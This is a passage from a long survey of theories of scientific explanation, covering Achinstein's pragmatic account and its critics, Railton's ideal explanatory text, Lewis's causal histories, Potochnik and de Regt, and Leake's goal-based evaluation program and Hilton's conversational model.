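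That reply deals with the guarantee, but it doesn't explain when an explanation is likely to work. Sometimes this is easy to tell. In an example Gaszczyk borrows from the philosopher Stephen Grimm, someone asks why you are late for work and you say "Traffic." They now understand, as easily as if you had told them when a meeting starts. But a listener can accept a longer answer on trust without following it.

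Suppose the researcher in Kim's example had read the paper on chromosome 21 aloud to the kindergartner, hoping that the boy would learn from it. On Achinstein's theory, the researcher would have explained the brother's condition to the boy, but badly.

### What the listener has to know

Achinstein defines understanding as a kind of knowledge. In Salmon's summary, a person understands q only if two things are true of some proposition p:

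- The person knows that p in particular answers Q correctly.
- p is, in Achinstein's term, a complete "content-giving" proposition for Q.

Achinstein first offers this as a necessary condition and later suggests that it is also sufficient.

The words "p in particular" exclude a student who knows only that the right answer is somewhere on page 40. She doesn't understand yet, because there is no particular answer that she knows to be correct. For the same reason, the boy could not come to understand his brother's condition just by trusting that whatever the paper says is true.

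A content-giving proposition is, roughly, one that states what the reason, cause or purpose is, rather than merely commenting on it. "The reason Nero fiddled is that he was happy" is content-giving, but "Nero's reason for fiddling was a private one" is not. Achinstein counts answers to questions about who, what, when and where as explanations, as well as answers to "why" questions.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that the notion is too vague and allows so many kinds of question that it is hard to find any interesting property an explanation must have to produce understanding. It gives two examples of answers that Achinstein would want to exclude. One is a tautology: "Mr. Pheeper died because Mr. Pheeper ceased to live." The other is the statement that light travels at 186,000 miles per second in a vacuum, which is correct but gives an incomprehensibly large number. Hearing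 that light can travel around the Earth seven and a half times in a second would mean more to most people.

The Nero and speed-of-light examples don't belong together. The figure of 186,000 miles per second means something to a physicist but may mean nothing to another listener. Yet according to Garzón Rodríguez, in *Peter Achinstein y el carácter pragmático de la explicación*, Achinstein thinks one can define "content-giving" without mentioning speakers or audiences. Achinstein would do better to keep to the narrow, almost grammatical idea in the Nero example and treat the speed of light as a correct answer that doesn't suit everybody.

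This makes the term clearer but less useful for ruling out bad answers. "The reason Mr. Pheeper died is that he ceased to live" has the same form as the sentence about Nero. Ceasing to live is not a reason for dying, so the answer is bad because it is incorrect, not because it lacks content. The difficulty is then to say what makes an answer correct.

### An answer paired with a kind of act

Since the same sentence can explain or criticise, Achinstein does not identify an explanation with a sentence, or even with the proposition it expresses. He identifies it with an ordered pair:

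$$E = \langle p,\ \text{explaining } q \rangle$$

The pair consists of a content-giving answer to Q and a type of act. In Achinstein's example of the tides, which Garzón Rodríguez gives, the answer is that the tides occur because of the moon's gravitational pull, and the type of act is explaining why they occur.

Garzón Rodríguez cannot imagine what type of act other than explaining could be paired with an explanatory proposition, and regrets that Achinstein gives no example. John's wife provides one, because what she produced pairs the proposition that he drank too much with the act of criticising him, and so is not an explanation. Hempel's theory has a similar gap. Salmon points out that on the 1948 account, the same argument can be an explanation in one context and a prediction in another, so the argument alone does not determine which it is.

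The pair contains a type of act rather than a particular act, so there can be an explanation of the tides that nobody has ever given. This brings Achinstein closer to Hempel than his starting point might suggest.

### Correct, and good to give

On this theory, an explanation is correct if the proposition in the pair is true. The proposition is about what the reason was, for example that Nero fiddled because he was happy. If Nero was happy but fiddled for some other reason, the proposition is false.

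A correct explanation can still be a poor one to give. As Salmon describes the problem, the explanation may not suit the listeners' knowledge and abilities, or it may be irrelevant to their interests. Achinstein therefore adds instructions, conditions that an answer must meet. An instruction might be to include a law, as Hempel would want, to give a cause, or to describe what happens at the microphysical level. For Achinstein, an explanation is good for a speaker to give to an audience if it is correct and follows instructions appropriate for that audience. Gaszczyk and others think it is too strict to demand truth.

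The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that the person asking the question ultimately determines the instructions. Achinstein's definition, which Salmon reproduces with slight changes, gives that person less control. Instructions I are appropriate for explaining q to an audience if all of the following hold:

- The audience does not already understand q in a way that satisfies I.
- Some answer to Q satisfies I, and citing it will enable the audience to understand q in that way.
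- The audience is interested in understanding q in that way.
- Understanding q in that way would be valuable for the audience.

Instructions are also appropriate if the speaker can reasonably believe that these conditions hold, even if the speaker has misjudged the audience. People are usually the best judges of what interests them, but they can be wrong about whether they would understand an answer or how valuable it would be to them.

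### The power cut

The encyclopedia illustrates instructions with a power cut. A householder who wants her electricity back on asks why it went off. Someone uses Maxwell's equations, the basic laws of electric and magnetic fields, to explain why there is no current in the house. To fill in the story, suppose that a heater and a kettle overloaded a circuit and tripped the circuit breaker, and that the reply takes the open circuit into account and contains no mistakes.

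The householder's question comes with an unspoken instruction to name something that somebody could fix. She does not yet understand the power cut in that way, and "the breaker tripped" would enable her to. She wants to know, and knowing would be valuable to her because she could then unplug the heater and reset the breaker. The instruction is also appropriate, so the answer about the breaker is a good one to give her.

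Another instruction is to derive the lack of current from fundamental laws. She does not understand the power cut in that way either. But she probably couldn't follow the derivation, she has no interest in it while she is standing in the dark, and it would not help her restore the power. The instruction is therefore not appropriate, and the answer that meets it is correct but not good.

Suppose instead that a physics student asks the question in class, after the lecturer has described the house, the heater, the kettle and the breaker. She already understands the power cut in the way the householder wanted to, so telling her "the breaker tripped" would be useless. The derivation suits her because she knows enough mathematics to follow it, wants to see how the equations apply to a circuit, and will have to do similar derivations in her exam. The change of audience reverses which explanation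 is useful, but doesn't make either one more or less correct.

If the student's own lights go out that evening, she too will want to hear about the breaker. She knows as much physics as she did in class, but she has a different task. How good an explanation is therefore depends on the listener's task as well as on what she knows.

Achinstein's definition also handles the family in Kim's example, which van Fraassen's theory could not. The chromosome paper is not a good explanation for the kindergartner, because hearing it would not enable him to understand the condition, or for the geneticist, because she already understands it in that way. The parents can follow the paper and may find it interesting, but it has no value for their decision about another child.

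The researcher could give the parents an even better answer. In most people with Down's syndrome, the extra chromosome results from a chance error in cell division. In a small minority, a parent carries a rearranged chromosome, which makes it more likely that a later child will have the condition. If the researcher tells the parents which of these happened, he is still explaining why their son has Down's syndrome, but his answer also bears on what they have to decide. Van Fraassen would have to say that the parents were asking a different question, whereas on Achinstein's theory they can ask the boy's question with an instruction of their own.

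The requirement that the audience be interested is harder to defend. Suppose the householder trips the breaker every evening and only wants to know which switch to press. She would benefit from learning that she shouldn't run the heater and the kettle together. But if she isn't interested in that, the requirement implies that no instruction calling for it is appropriate, and that a friend who tells her anyway has not given her a good explanation. That seems wrong. One might say that she would be interested if she realised how much trouble it would save her, but the requirement concerns her actual interests.

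The definition also treats an understanding as either valuable or not, so it cannot rank two answers that would both help the householder, even if one would help her much more.

### Why there is no universal model

Achinstein concludes that no set of instructions is appropriate for every scientific explanation. According to Salmon, Achinstein argues for this from several important historical cases, but an everyday example also illustrates it. An engineer asks why the pressure in a sealed tank has risen. An instruction to describe the molecules would produce an answer about how fast they move and how hard they strike the walls. That answer might be right for a chemistry class, but the engineer needs to know that somebody left the heating on.

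Hempel could accept this argument, since he never said that every explanation that fits his model is worth giving to everyone. Another of Achinstein's arguments concerns correct explanations. In an essay in *Evidence, explanation, and realism*, Achinstein (2010) considers whether there can be a model of explanation at all and concludes that there cannot be one of the traditional kind.

He thinks that philosophers who look for such a model want it to meet two requirements:

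- **No entailment by singular sentences.** When the explanandum is a particular event, the explanans must not contain any statement or finite set of statements about particular things that entails the explanandum without help from a law.
- **The a priori requirement.** The truth of the explanans is the only thing that anyone needs to establish by observation. Everything else about whether it correctly explains the explanandum must be a matter of logic or definition.

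Hempel's model was supposed to work like this. An investigator finds out whether the premises are true, and a logician can do the rest.

A standard example shows why it is difficult to have both. Suppose a man swallows a pound of arsenic, and it is a law that anyone who does so dies within a day. He does die within a day, but only because a bus runs him over before the poison has any effect. The premises are true, one of them is a law, and together they entail that he dies within a day. Yet the arsenic does not explain his death, and we have to investigate how he died to find this out, because it cannot be deduced from the premises.

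A defender of the model could also require the premise that the arsenic caused his death within the day. That premise is false, so requiring it would rule out the bad explanation. But in a case where the arsenic did kill someone, the same premise would be a statement about a particular event that entails the death on its own, and the law would no longer be needed. Achinstein argues that any model that satisfies one of the requirements will violate the other.

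Salmon had worked hard on a model of his own, but he came to agree that there can be no such model. In his view, an adequate explanation identifies the mechanisms that brought the event about, and people have to investigate the world to find out what kinds of mechanism it contains.

Salmon nevertheless thought that Achinstein's account of correctness begs the question. Hempel wanted to specify when we are entitled to say that the reason Nero fiddled is that he was happy. Achinstein says that the explanation is correct if that statement is true. He does not say how Nero's happiness has to be related to his fiddling, or why Caesar's assassination is not a reason Nero fiddled. Achinstein anticipated this objection and answered it in his book, but Salmon was not convinced. Douven wrote in 2011 that Achinstein's theory was no longer influential, largely because of the criticisms, and wished that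 Achinstein had added a note on why he thought it was still correct.

Salmon's objection seems fair but limited. He accepts that there is no a priori test for correct explanations, so he can't blame Achinstein for failing to supply one. He can still ask what sort of fact makes one thing the reason for another. "Mechanisms" is at least the beginning of an answer, and would give the inquest some idea of what to look for.

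Nickel argues that some limits on explanation apply in every context and every subject. Astronomers accept that the moon appears where it does because of where it was earlier, but not that it appears there because of where it will be later, even if they can calculate its later position. Nickel thinks that such differences in direction come from fixed conditions on when a "because" statement is true. Which true statements answer a question may still depend on the context. For example, even if Bill Clinton is the guy at the bar, saying so will not always answer "Who is Bill Clinton?"

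This conflicts with Achinstein less than it might seem. A limit that all correct explanations satisfy is not a complete test for correctness, so Nickel could be right even if every traditional model fails. The limit also doesn't determine which correct explanation is good for whom. The householder and the student can need different answers, and neither has to accept that the moon's future explains its present.

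### Strongly and weakly pragmatic

Critics and defenders of models like Hempel's had argued about whether explanation is "pragmatic" without always making clear what they meant. Achinstein (1985) set out to clarify the term in *The Pragmatic Character of Explanation*. According to Garzón Rodríguez's reconstruction, Achinstein began with Hempel's sense of the word, in which a statement about explanation is pragmatic if it contains terms for an explainer or an audience, or if its truth conditions can't be stated without such terms. Explaining something to a person is therefore pragmatic, but Hempel thought that explaining in his other sense was not.

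By this standard, van Fraassen's theory is not pragmatic either. Achinstein takes his example from the American national anthem, in which the flag still flies over Fort McHenry after a night of British bombardment. Suppose someone says that the British failure to take the fort explains why our flag is still there. On van Fraassen's theory, this statement is incomplete until context supplies a contrast class (the British flag could have been there instead) and a relevance relation (the speaker is giving the events that led up to the result). The speaker's interests help a listener work out what these are. But once the statement includes them, its truth depends on the battle and the flags, not on anyone's interests.

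The same goes for van Fraassen's criteria for ranking answers. They refer to probabilities, rival answers and background information K, but not to any person. People in different situations will use a different K, but Achinstein points out that this is also true of Hempel's model of statistical explanation and does not make that model pragmatic.

Van Fraassen could reply that he was using the word in his own way, and that context does have a role in his theory that it lacks in Hempel's. That would be reasonable, but Achinstein has still identified why the kindergartner was a problem for the theory. Once the question and the background information are fixed, van Fraassen's verdict on an answer does not depend on who hears it or whether they can follow it.

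Achinstein's own theory does count as pragmatic in Hempel's sense, though by a roundabout route. To say that E is an explanation of q is to say that E is a pair whose second member is the act-type of explaining q. He then defines that act-type by referring to people who explain. In symbols, a type of act $a$ is a type of explaining q if and only if:

$$\forall S\,\big(S \text{ performs an act of type } a \;\leftrightarrow\; \exists u\,(S \text{ explains } q \text{ by uttering } u)\big)$$

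So a full account of what an explanation is has to mention explainers. An obvious objection is that this mention is unnecessary if it never matters who is explaining or listening, since an account that left people out would then give the same results.

Achinstein replied by dividing pragmatic statements into two groups. A statement is strongly pragmatic if its truth can change with the person who gives or receives the explanation. "The tripped breaker is a good explanation to give her" is strongly pragmatic, because it is true if "her" means the householder and false if it means the student in class. A statement is weakly pragmatic if one has to mention explainers or audiences to say when it is true, but its truth doesn't depend on who they are. "The tripped breaker correctly explains the power cut" is weakly pragmatic, because it is true whoever hears it.

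Garzón Rodríguez thinks that Hempel could repeat the objection. Hempel could grant that every explanation is addressed to somebody and still insist that this is irrelevant unless changing the person can change what is true. "Weakly pragmatic" would then be another name for what he called non-pragmatic, and explanation would be as objective as he wanted.

The best defence of Achinstein is that mentioning the act of explaining serves a purpose even when the listener's identity does not matter, because it distinguishes the physician's explanation of John's illness from his wife's complaint about it. But this shows only that an explanation has to be the kind of thing people use to explain, not that its correctness depends on the audience. On Achinstein's own theory, correctness does not depend on the audience, and Maxwell's equations explain the power cut as correctly to the householder as to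 the student.

Garzón Rodríguez therefore seems to be right about correct explanations, since Achinstein added an audience to the definition but the audience doesn't affect which explanations count as correct. The objection doesn't apply to Achinstein's account of good explanations, because whether an explanation is good to give does depend on the listener. Hempel had left that question to psychologists.

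## The rival view: one set of facts, many selections (1981 to 2017)

Other philosophers writing in the same years as Achinstein held that the same facts explain an event for everyone, and that context only helps a speaker decide which of them to mention. On this view, a speaker who gives a correct but useless explanation has chosen badly from those facts.

### The ideal explanatory text

Peter Railton, an American philosopher, came to this view through a problem about chance. Railton (1981), in *Probability, Explanation, and Information*, asks what it takes to explain why a particular uranium nucleus decayed when it did. He thinks a full explanation has four parts:

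- A derivation, from quantum mechanics, of a law about uranium-238. The law gives the probability that a nucleus will decay within a time $t$ if no outside radiation disturbs it. Here $\lambda$ is a constant for that kind of nucleus:

$$P(\text{decay within } t) = 1 - e^{-\lambda t}$$

- The particular fact that this was a nucleus of uranium-238 and that no radiation disturbed it.
- The conclusion that it had that probability of decaying.
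- A remark that it did decay.

The remark doesn't follow from the rest, because the decay happened by chance. Unlike Hempel, Railton accepts an explanation even if it gives the event a tiny probability. His problem is that people don't normally explain things this way. If someone asks why a Geiger counter is clicking, a physicist says "because that rock contains uranium". The answer contains no law and no derivation, but it seems acceptable.

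Railton's solution is to call the full account an "ideal explanatory text" and to treat the short answer as information about it. A statement provides explanatory information to the extent that it would help someone who didn't know the text answer questions about its contents. Explaining is therefore a matter of degree. "Because it was unstable" gives a little information about why a muon (a short-lived particle) decayed, since it rules out a collision with another particle as the cause. The answer about the rock gives more, and a physics textbook gives much more than either.

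For an event with ordinary causes, the ideal text would describe every link in the network of causes leading up to it, with all the laws and mechanisms involved, at every level of detail. If time is infinitely divisible, the text is infinitely long. Railton thinks scientists want to be able to fill in whichever part somebody asks about, not to write the whole text. Scientists in different fields fill in different parts of the same text. A chemist may not care how her reagents came into being, but a cosmologist does, and a geologist wants to know how those substances came to be spread over the Earth's surface.

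Railton expects speakers to adapt their answers to their listeners, who may already know the rest of a longer answer, lack the background to follow it, or be short of time. But he warns against treating every virtue of an explanation as an explanatory virtue. One explanation may be easier than another to apply, or to translate into modern Greek, without being a better explanation.

His scale leaves the actual audience out as well. He defines the amount of information in a statement for somebody who understands every term in the ideal text but doesn't know what the text contains. The kindergartner in Kim's example is not such a person, so his confusion doesn't lower the score of the paper on chromosome 21. Railton also notices that even "the ideal text contains more than a hundred words of English" would count as explanatory information. He can't exclude it by ruling out information about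 the form of the text, because it is informative to learn that a text is about probabilities. He leaves such statements at the bottom of the scale and admits that he has no adequate theory of the kind of information he is talking about.

### Lewis's causal histories

David Lewis, who acknowledged a large debt to Railton, kept the idea that explanations draw on one set of facts but dropped Railton's ideal text. In *Causal Explanation* (1986), he holds that "to explain an event is to provide some information about its causal history". This history contains the event, whatever it depended on, whatever those things depended on, and so on back. One event depends on another if it would not have happened without the other, or would have been much less probable.

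In Lewis's example, the causes of a car crash include an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver, a blind corner and an approaching car. They also include the availability of petrol and the birth of the driver's paternal grandmother. One person might say the cause was the tyre, another the drink, and a third the upbringing that made the driver reckless. Lewis thinks they can all accept the same causal history and disagree only about which part matters most for some inquiry, such as finding the part that is most blameworthy or easiest to put right.

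Information about a causal history doesn't have to name a cause. If a CIA man was in the room by coincidence when His Excellency dropped dead, saying so tells the listener that no plot was involved. Lewis finds some information even in the standard example of an empty explanation, a doctor's claim that opium sends people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". The doctor has at least ruled out the possibility that opium is inert and its sellers secretly give customers a real sleeping drug.

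Since so little is needed to count as explaining, Lewis needs some way to say what is wrong with bad explanations. He lists seven faults:

1. The information is false.
2. There is too little of it, or the possibilities it leaves open are too scattered.
3. It is true, but the explainer had no good reason to believe it.
4. The listener knew it already.
5. It concerns a part of the history that the listener isn't interested in.
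6. There is too much of it, or it is too jumbled to take in, or the listener has no reason to believe it.
7. It leaves the listener's existing mistakes uncorrected.

The list covers everyone in Kim's example. The chromosome paper was old news to the geneticist, too much for the boy, and the wrong part of the causal history for his parents. Lewis can account for these cases without giving the parents a different question, as van Fraassen does, or adding a special set of instructions, as Achinstein does.

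He then points out that nothing on the list is peculiar to explanation, since the same faults could spoil a description of Melbourne's rail and tram network. He concludes that the pragmatics of explanation is not a special subject. To prove him wrong, one would have to show that explanations can fail an audience in a way that nothing else can.

Lewis treats contrasts as another guide to selection. In his example, he went to Melbourne in 1979, rather than to Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington, because Monash University invited him. He also went because he liked places with good friends, cool weather and plenty of trains, but those reasons would have applied equally to a trip to one of the others. A speaker explaining why he went to Melbourne rather than Oxford therefore leaves out whatever the causal histories of the two trips would have shared. Lewis uses the contrast to select part of the answer,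 whereas van Fraassen made it part of the question.

Railton and Lewis don't fully agree about what the explanatory facts are. Suppose a star stops collapsing because the laws of physics allow no denser state. Lewis calls this negative information about causes, namely that nothing made the star stop. According to Salmon, Railton accepts non-causal explanations based on such laws and gives them their own kind of ideal text.

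### Relevance and salience

Salmon thought that Railton's distinction could settle much of the old quarrel between the logical empiricists, who had been describing the ideal text, and philosophers such as Scriven, who had been describing how people choose from it. Facts belong in the text if they are objectively relevant, but which of them are salient, or worth bringing up, depends on what the questioner wants to know, already knows and can absorb. The position of the stars at Kennedy's birth isn't in the text about his death, so it can't explain the date of his death to anyone, even to someone who believes in astrology.

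This supplies the limit that Salmon and Kitcher found missing from van Fraassen's theory, but it leaves open what makes a fact belong in the text. Railton's answer is laws and mechanisms, though he admits that he has nothing very definite to say about what describing a mechanism involves. Salmon grants that Railton left the nature of laws and of causality unresolved. Lloyd and Anderson's point that people can rely only on accepted science also applies to the ideal text, but the text does at least make clear what it would mean for everyone to be wrong about why something happened.

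Hanson's road death fits Salmon's division of labour very well. The shrubbery hid the bend, the driver was careless, the brakes were defective, and the crash caused the haemorrhage. A coroner could put all of this into one report without contradicting the planner, the barrister, the carriage-builder or the physician. The physician's answer is useless to the council because it describes what the crash did to the victim rather than what led to the crash.

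Michael Strevens, in his book *Depth* (2008), separates explanation from communication even more sharply. For him, an explanation in the primary sense is a set of facts in the world. In a passage that *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) quotes, he says that a philosopher has to learn to see past scientists' ways of communicating to the explanatory facts themselves. Philosophers may study those ways of communicating for the same reason that astronomers study how the atmosphere distorts light. It helps them see the stars, which the atmosphere doesn't change.

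Strevens includes fewer facts in an explanation than Lewis does. As Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews summarises *Depth*, a causal influence belongs to the explanation only if it made a difference to whether the event occurred. The gravity of Mars pulled very slightly on Hanson's car, but the crash would have happened anyway. A speaker can therefore leave Mars out because it isn't part of the explanation, and not only for the listener's sake. The test does depend on how someone describes the event, since Mars might make a difference to exactly where the car came to rest, to the millionth of a millimetre. Strevens can accept this, because the more precise description gives us a different fact to explain.

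### Faye: the situation decides what counts

A philosopher can make the audience part of explanation and still accept much of this. Sintonen's *Explanation* (1989) analyses explaining as a relation between five things: a speaker, a listener, the fact to be explained, the words uttered and the problem context. "Because he was a heavy smoker" is an acceptable answer to "Why did John get lung cancer?" only for someone who didn't already know that John smoked, or that smoking causes the disease. But Sintonen also requires that John has cancer because of what the answer states, and whether this is true doesn't depend on who is asking.

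The Danish philosopher Jan Faye objects in *The Pragmatic-Rhetorical Theory of Explanation* that, on Sintonen's analysis, Hempel's logic could still be what makes an answer relevant. He thinks the analysis leaves out the questioner's own interest. Once that is included, Faye says, an explanation is never entirely objective, because it is always given from some cultural or personal perspective. He offers to incorporate the rival theories into his own, just as Salmon offered to incorporate his. He treats citing a law or a causal mechanism as one goal that an explanation can have when the situation makes it appropriate.

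One of Faye's arguments comes from physics. The lines in an atom's spectrum are slightly broad, partly because the atom interacts with the radiation it emits. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright found six ways of treating this, using three different equations, and physicists choose whichever suits their problem. Faye infers that nobody can separate the explanation from the purposes behind that choice. This is awkward for Hempel, who thought the covering law provides the explanation, but not for Lewis, because Faye himself says that the causal explanation is the same in all six.

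Faye also argues that a theory of explanation should cover the humanities, where people explain motives and meanings. Lewis can treat motives as causes, as he did with his trip to Melbourne. Meanings are harder for him because his thesis covers only events and kinds of events. Someone who explains what a line of a poem means isn't obviously describing the causal history of anything, and neither Lewis nor Railton says what the common stock of facts would be there.

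Faye takes another argument, about language, from John Searle. When we say "The cat is on the mat", we assume that gravity makes one direction down. If a cat and a mat were floating in space, touching, the mat would be as much on the cat as the cat on the mat. The conditions under which the sentence is true depend on many such assumptions, and nobody can list them all. If scientific sentences are like this, an ideal text that means the same to everyone looks impossible. This is less of a problem for Lewis or Strevens, who locate the explanation in the facts rather than in a text. Once we have settled what "on" means, whether the cat is on the mat doesn't depend on who is asking.

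Faye could have found some support in one of Lewis's own examples. Light passes through a certain point in a block of glass because that point lies on the quickest path from where the light enters to where it leaves. Light can't compare paths in advance and choose one, so this hardly sounds like a causal explanation. Lewis replies that the statement does give information about causes if the listener knows enough optics to supply the missing premises. The same true sentence can therefore explain something to a physicist but not to someone who knows no optics. Lewis would say that all communication relies on shared background, but on his account, whether a statement explains still depends partly on the listener.

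### Potochnik: which dependence matters

Angela Potochnik, a philosopher at the University of Cincinnati, agrees with Strevens that an explanation must describe what is really responsible for what it explains. But Potochnik (2016) argues in *Scientific Explanation* that the audience helps determine which facts those are. Her example is food sharing among vampire bats. When the bats gather after a night's hunting, those that have fed bring up some blood for those that have not.

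Strevens can let the questioner choose between different explananda, such as why bats share food and how they regurgitate blood. Lewis can deal with different contrasts, such as why bats share selectively rather than not at all, and why they share selectively rather than with every bat. Potochnik therefore keeps the explanandum and the contrast the same, and asks only why bats share selectively rather than not at all.

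Potochnik says there are still two explanations. One is reciprocal altruism. An unsuccessful hunter runs such a high risk of starving that bats do better if they share food and others later share with them. The other is that sharers raise more young, which may inherit genes for sharing or learn to share from the adults that raise them. Each explanation sums up in a word or a single number what the other describes in detail. Potochnik says that for a biologist who wants to know what natural selection did, an account of how the trait passes from one generation to the next is not an explanation.

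Lewis could reply that both accounts are parts of a larger one. Potochnik answers that combining them would make a worse explanation for either audience, and not just because it would be too long. Adding the genetics to an account of the benefits of sharing would suggest that the benefits depend on the genetics, which they don't. The combined account would then get the facts wrong because it ignored what the audience wanted. Potochnik is trying to identify the special kind of failure that Lewis said did not exist.

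The argument doesn't quite succeed. The biologist could add "the benefits would be the same if the young learned to share", and the longer account would no longer suggest anything false. Such an addition can cancel a misleading hint, but not a false statement. The combined account therefore seems true but badly put together, and a guide to the Melbourne trams could have the same fault. Potochnik says a full defence of her claim would need more than she gives in this paper.

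She does show, as van Fraassen also thought, that neither the explanandum nor the contrast settles which answer a researcher needs. She also complains that a collection of everything an event depends on gives scientists no guidance about what to write. Lewis would agree, and would tell them to find out what their readers want to know. But a theory of explanation that leaves out readers' interests does little to explain why one of two true accounts is better science.

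### De Regt: theories and the skills to use them

In *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017), the Dutch philosopher of science Henk de Regt argues that scientists need skill as well as a theory to produce an explanation, because they have to build a model of the case and decide what to simplify and what to ignore. He calls a theory intelligible to a group of scientists if its features suit their skills well enough for them to use it. One test is whether they can see roughly what the theory implies in a given case without doing the exact calculation.

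A physicist who is used to working with the theory that gases consist of moving molecules sees at once that heating the engineer's sealed tank will raise the pressure, because the molecules will move faster and hit the walls harder and more often. A student may know the theory's equations by heart but be unable to predict this without putting in the numbers. The theory is intelligible to the physicist but not yet to the student, so intelligibility can't be a property of the theory alone.

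This counts against Lewis's suggestion that understanding an event might just mean possessing information about its causes, because the student has that information and still doesn't understand the event. The example doesn't show that the pressure rises for different reasons depending on whether the physicist or the student is watching, and de Regt's argument doesn't require that.

### Three claims about plurality

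People on both sides of this debate tend to run together three claims:

- No single explanation suits every audience.
- One fact can have several correct explanations.
- Whether an explanation is correct depends on the audience.

Both sides accept that no single explanation suits every audience. Hempel said so, and Lewis's list of faults would make little sense otherwise. Examples like the kindergartner and the householder in the dark therefore can't show which side is right, however many anyone collects.

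Nearly everybody also accepts that one fact can have several correct explanations, but they disagree about whether these explanations form a single whole. Lewis and Railton think they do. Van Fraassen thinks they answer different questions and there is no whole. Potochnik thinks such a whole would not be an explanation that any scientist was looking for.

The main disagreement is over whether correctness depends on the audience. Railton, Lewis, Salmon and Strevens deny that it does. Achinstein also denies it, although he emphasizes audiences, and van Fraassen in effect denies it once the question and the background knowledge are fixed. De Regt can remain neutral. Faye comes closest to accepting the claim outright, since he lets the situation decide what counts as an explanation at all. Potochnik accepts a restricted version, in which how the bats evolved doesn't depend on who is asking, but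 the audience's interests help determine which facts about their evolution are the explanation.

One event can have several correct explanations without correctness varying by audience. The physician and the planner explain the road death differently, and both are right, but the physician's answer, the haemorrhage, is just as correct when given to the council. To show that correctness varies, one would need an answer that is correct for the physician and wrong for the planner, not just useless to him. Potochnik's combined account of the bats was meant to be such a case.

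## How goals and knowledge change people's judgements of explanations (1990 to 2026)

The philosophers in these debates mostly tested their theories against invented cases and their own sense of which answers were good enough. Around 1990, a computer scientist tried to define what different people need from an explanation, in terms precise enough for a program to check. Psychologists were starting to test whether people's judgements of explanations change with the listener and the task.

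In *Goal-based Explanation Evaluation*, Leake (1991) imagines a company that goes bankrupt because of bad management and high local taxes, either of which would have been enough to ruin it. The explanation about taxes is useful to a local politician who wants to prevent more bankruptcies, because government can lower taxes but can't control a company's managers. The explanation about management is more useful to a shareholder in another company, in a state with low taxes, because bad managers might be a danger to her shares while high taxes are not.

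Both explanations are valid, so choosing the one more likely to be true would not help either person. Listing all the causes would not solve the problem, because the bankruptcy also depended on rival products, consumer demand, the bankruptcy laws and much else.

Lower taxes would not have saved this company, because its managers would have ruined it anyway. The explanation is useful to the politician for what it suggests about other companies.

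Leake knew Hanson's example of a road accident and van Fraassen's use of it, and agreed that the right explanation depends on context. He wanted to show how a person's goal determines what the explanation must contain. In his theory, a surprising event gives somebody a goal, the goal suggests a plan, and a good explanation supplies the information the plan requires.

### Nine reasons to ask about layoffs

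Leake's main example is a company that suffers from high taxes, foreign competition and old equipment, and has no union. Its managers promise not to lay anybody off, but a week later there are rumours that they will lay off a fifth of the workforce. Leake lists nine purposes for which people might want an explanation, and his program, ACCEPTER, had checks for six of them.

| Who asks, and why | An explanation that would serve | What the program checks |
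|---|---|---|
| Someone who believed the promise and wants to know if the news is true | A newspaper found a secret memo with a timetable for the layoffs | The reasons, and the steps from them to the event, fit what it already believes |
| The same person, who wants to know where her earlier belief went wrong | The manager she trusted is dishonest | At least one cause is unexpected |
| A laid-off worker who wants a warning next time | The falling share price forced the company to cut costs | The causes make the event likely, one of them is unusual, and people can find out about them early enough |
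| A politician who wants to end the layoffs | Taxes are too high | A cause produced the problem, would produce it again, doesn't result from another continuing fault, and is something the person can fix |
| A worker who still has a job and wants to keep it | Without a union, the workers had a contract that gave them no security | A cause produced the event, and the person can block it in time |
| The manager, who wants to deflect blame | An outside expert shaped the decision | Somebody could have foreseen and prevented the event, or did something wrong in itself |
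| A laid-off worker who is deciding whether to look for another job | The cause is long-term foreign competition, not a temporary surplus of stock | None |
| The owner of another factory, who wants to learn from the decision | The managers had particular reasons for preferring layoffs to more advertising | None |
| A consultant with a theory about population trends and layoffs | The layoffs had causes that the theory covers | None |

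Each of these explanations is sufficient only for its own purpose. Even ending the layoffs requires different information from preventing new ones. A union might protect the remaining workers, but it would probably not persuade the company to rehire those it laid off.

ACCEPTER processed about 20 simple news stories and evaluated about 30 explanations of them. A user chose an explanation and a purpose, and the program checked whether some of the causes in the explanation's causal chain met all the requirements for that purpose. One story was about the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded soon after its launch in 1986. "The boosters burned through" explains the explosion but gives no useful warning, because by then it is too late to stop the launch. The program also rejected the launch itself as a warning sign, since launches are routine. It accepted the cold weather, which had made the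 booster seals brittle, because cold was unusual for a launch and an astronaut who knew about it beforehand could refuse to fly.

In another story, the explanation for a racehorse's death was that it had run a race with an inherited heart defect. Such defects aren't visible, but the program had a record that an electrocardiogram can detect them, so it accepted the explanation as useful to an owner who wanted to protect other horses. For a recalled car, the program accepted "the manufacturer has bad quality control" for predicting defects but rejected it for repairs, because a repair requires knowing which part is faulty.

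The checks were crude. For example, the program classed a fault as repairable if it could find a suitable repair plan in its memory. Leake also wrote the standards himself, so the results don't show that people use the same ones. But the standards do make Achinstein's "instructions" much more specific. Achinstein says that an explanation should give an audience a valuable kind of understanding, and the table lists what that understanding would have to include for a worker who wants to predict the next layoffs.

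An incomplete explanation can pass these checks. Someone who knows little about cars may notice that hers often fails to start on cold days and conclude that the cold has something to do with it. That is enough reason to keep the car in the garage on cold nights, even though it doesn't explain why the car sometimes starts anyway and Hempel would want much more from an explanation.

An explanation can also serve the purpose of the person giving it. In the film *Breaking Away*, a car dies during a test drive, and the salesman tells the buyer that he must have put expensive petrol in it by mistake. Leake points out that this serves the salesman better than the truth would. It serves the buyer badly, so an explanation that is "good for a purpose" may not be good for the audience.

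### What the listener does not know

Leake was mainly concerned with what people want to do. *A conversational model of causal explanation* (Hilton, 1991) restates a psychological theory from 1990 that pays more attention to what people already know. In this theory, a good explanation follows the four rules that the philosopher Paul Grice proposed for cooperative conversation: it is true (or probably true), informative, relevant and clear.

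Hilton divides explaining into finding the most probable cause and "tuning" the answer to the question and the listener. Suppose someone who knows nothing about rockets hears that Challenger exploded because of the cold. She can't see the relevance until she learns that rubber rings sealed the boosters and that rubber loses its flexibility in the cold. If she already knows about the cold, the speaker should tell her about the seals instead. Making an explanation more informative can also make it more likely to be wrong. "Something about the booster rocket" is likely to be true but too vague to be useful, and each added detail increases the risk of error.

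Hilton tested how new information affects people's judgements of an explanation. In one of his cases, a factory worker blames his lung cancer on his workplace, where the cancer rate is nine times that of comparable industries. Participants then learned that the worker smoked heavily and that lung cancer ran in his family. They became less confident that the factory had caused his cancer, and rated the explanation as less true, informative, relevant and good.

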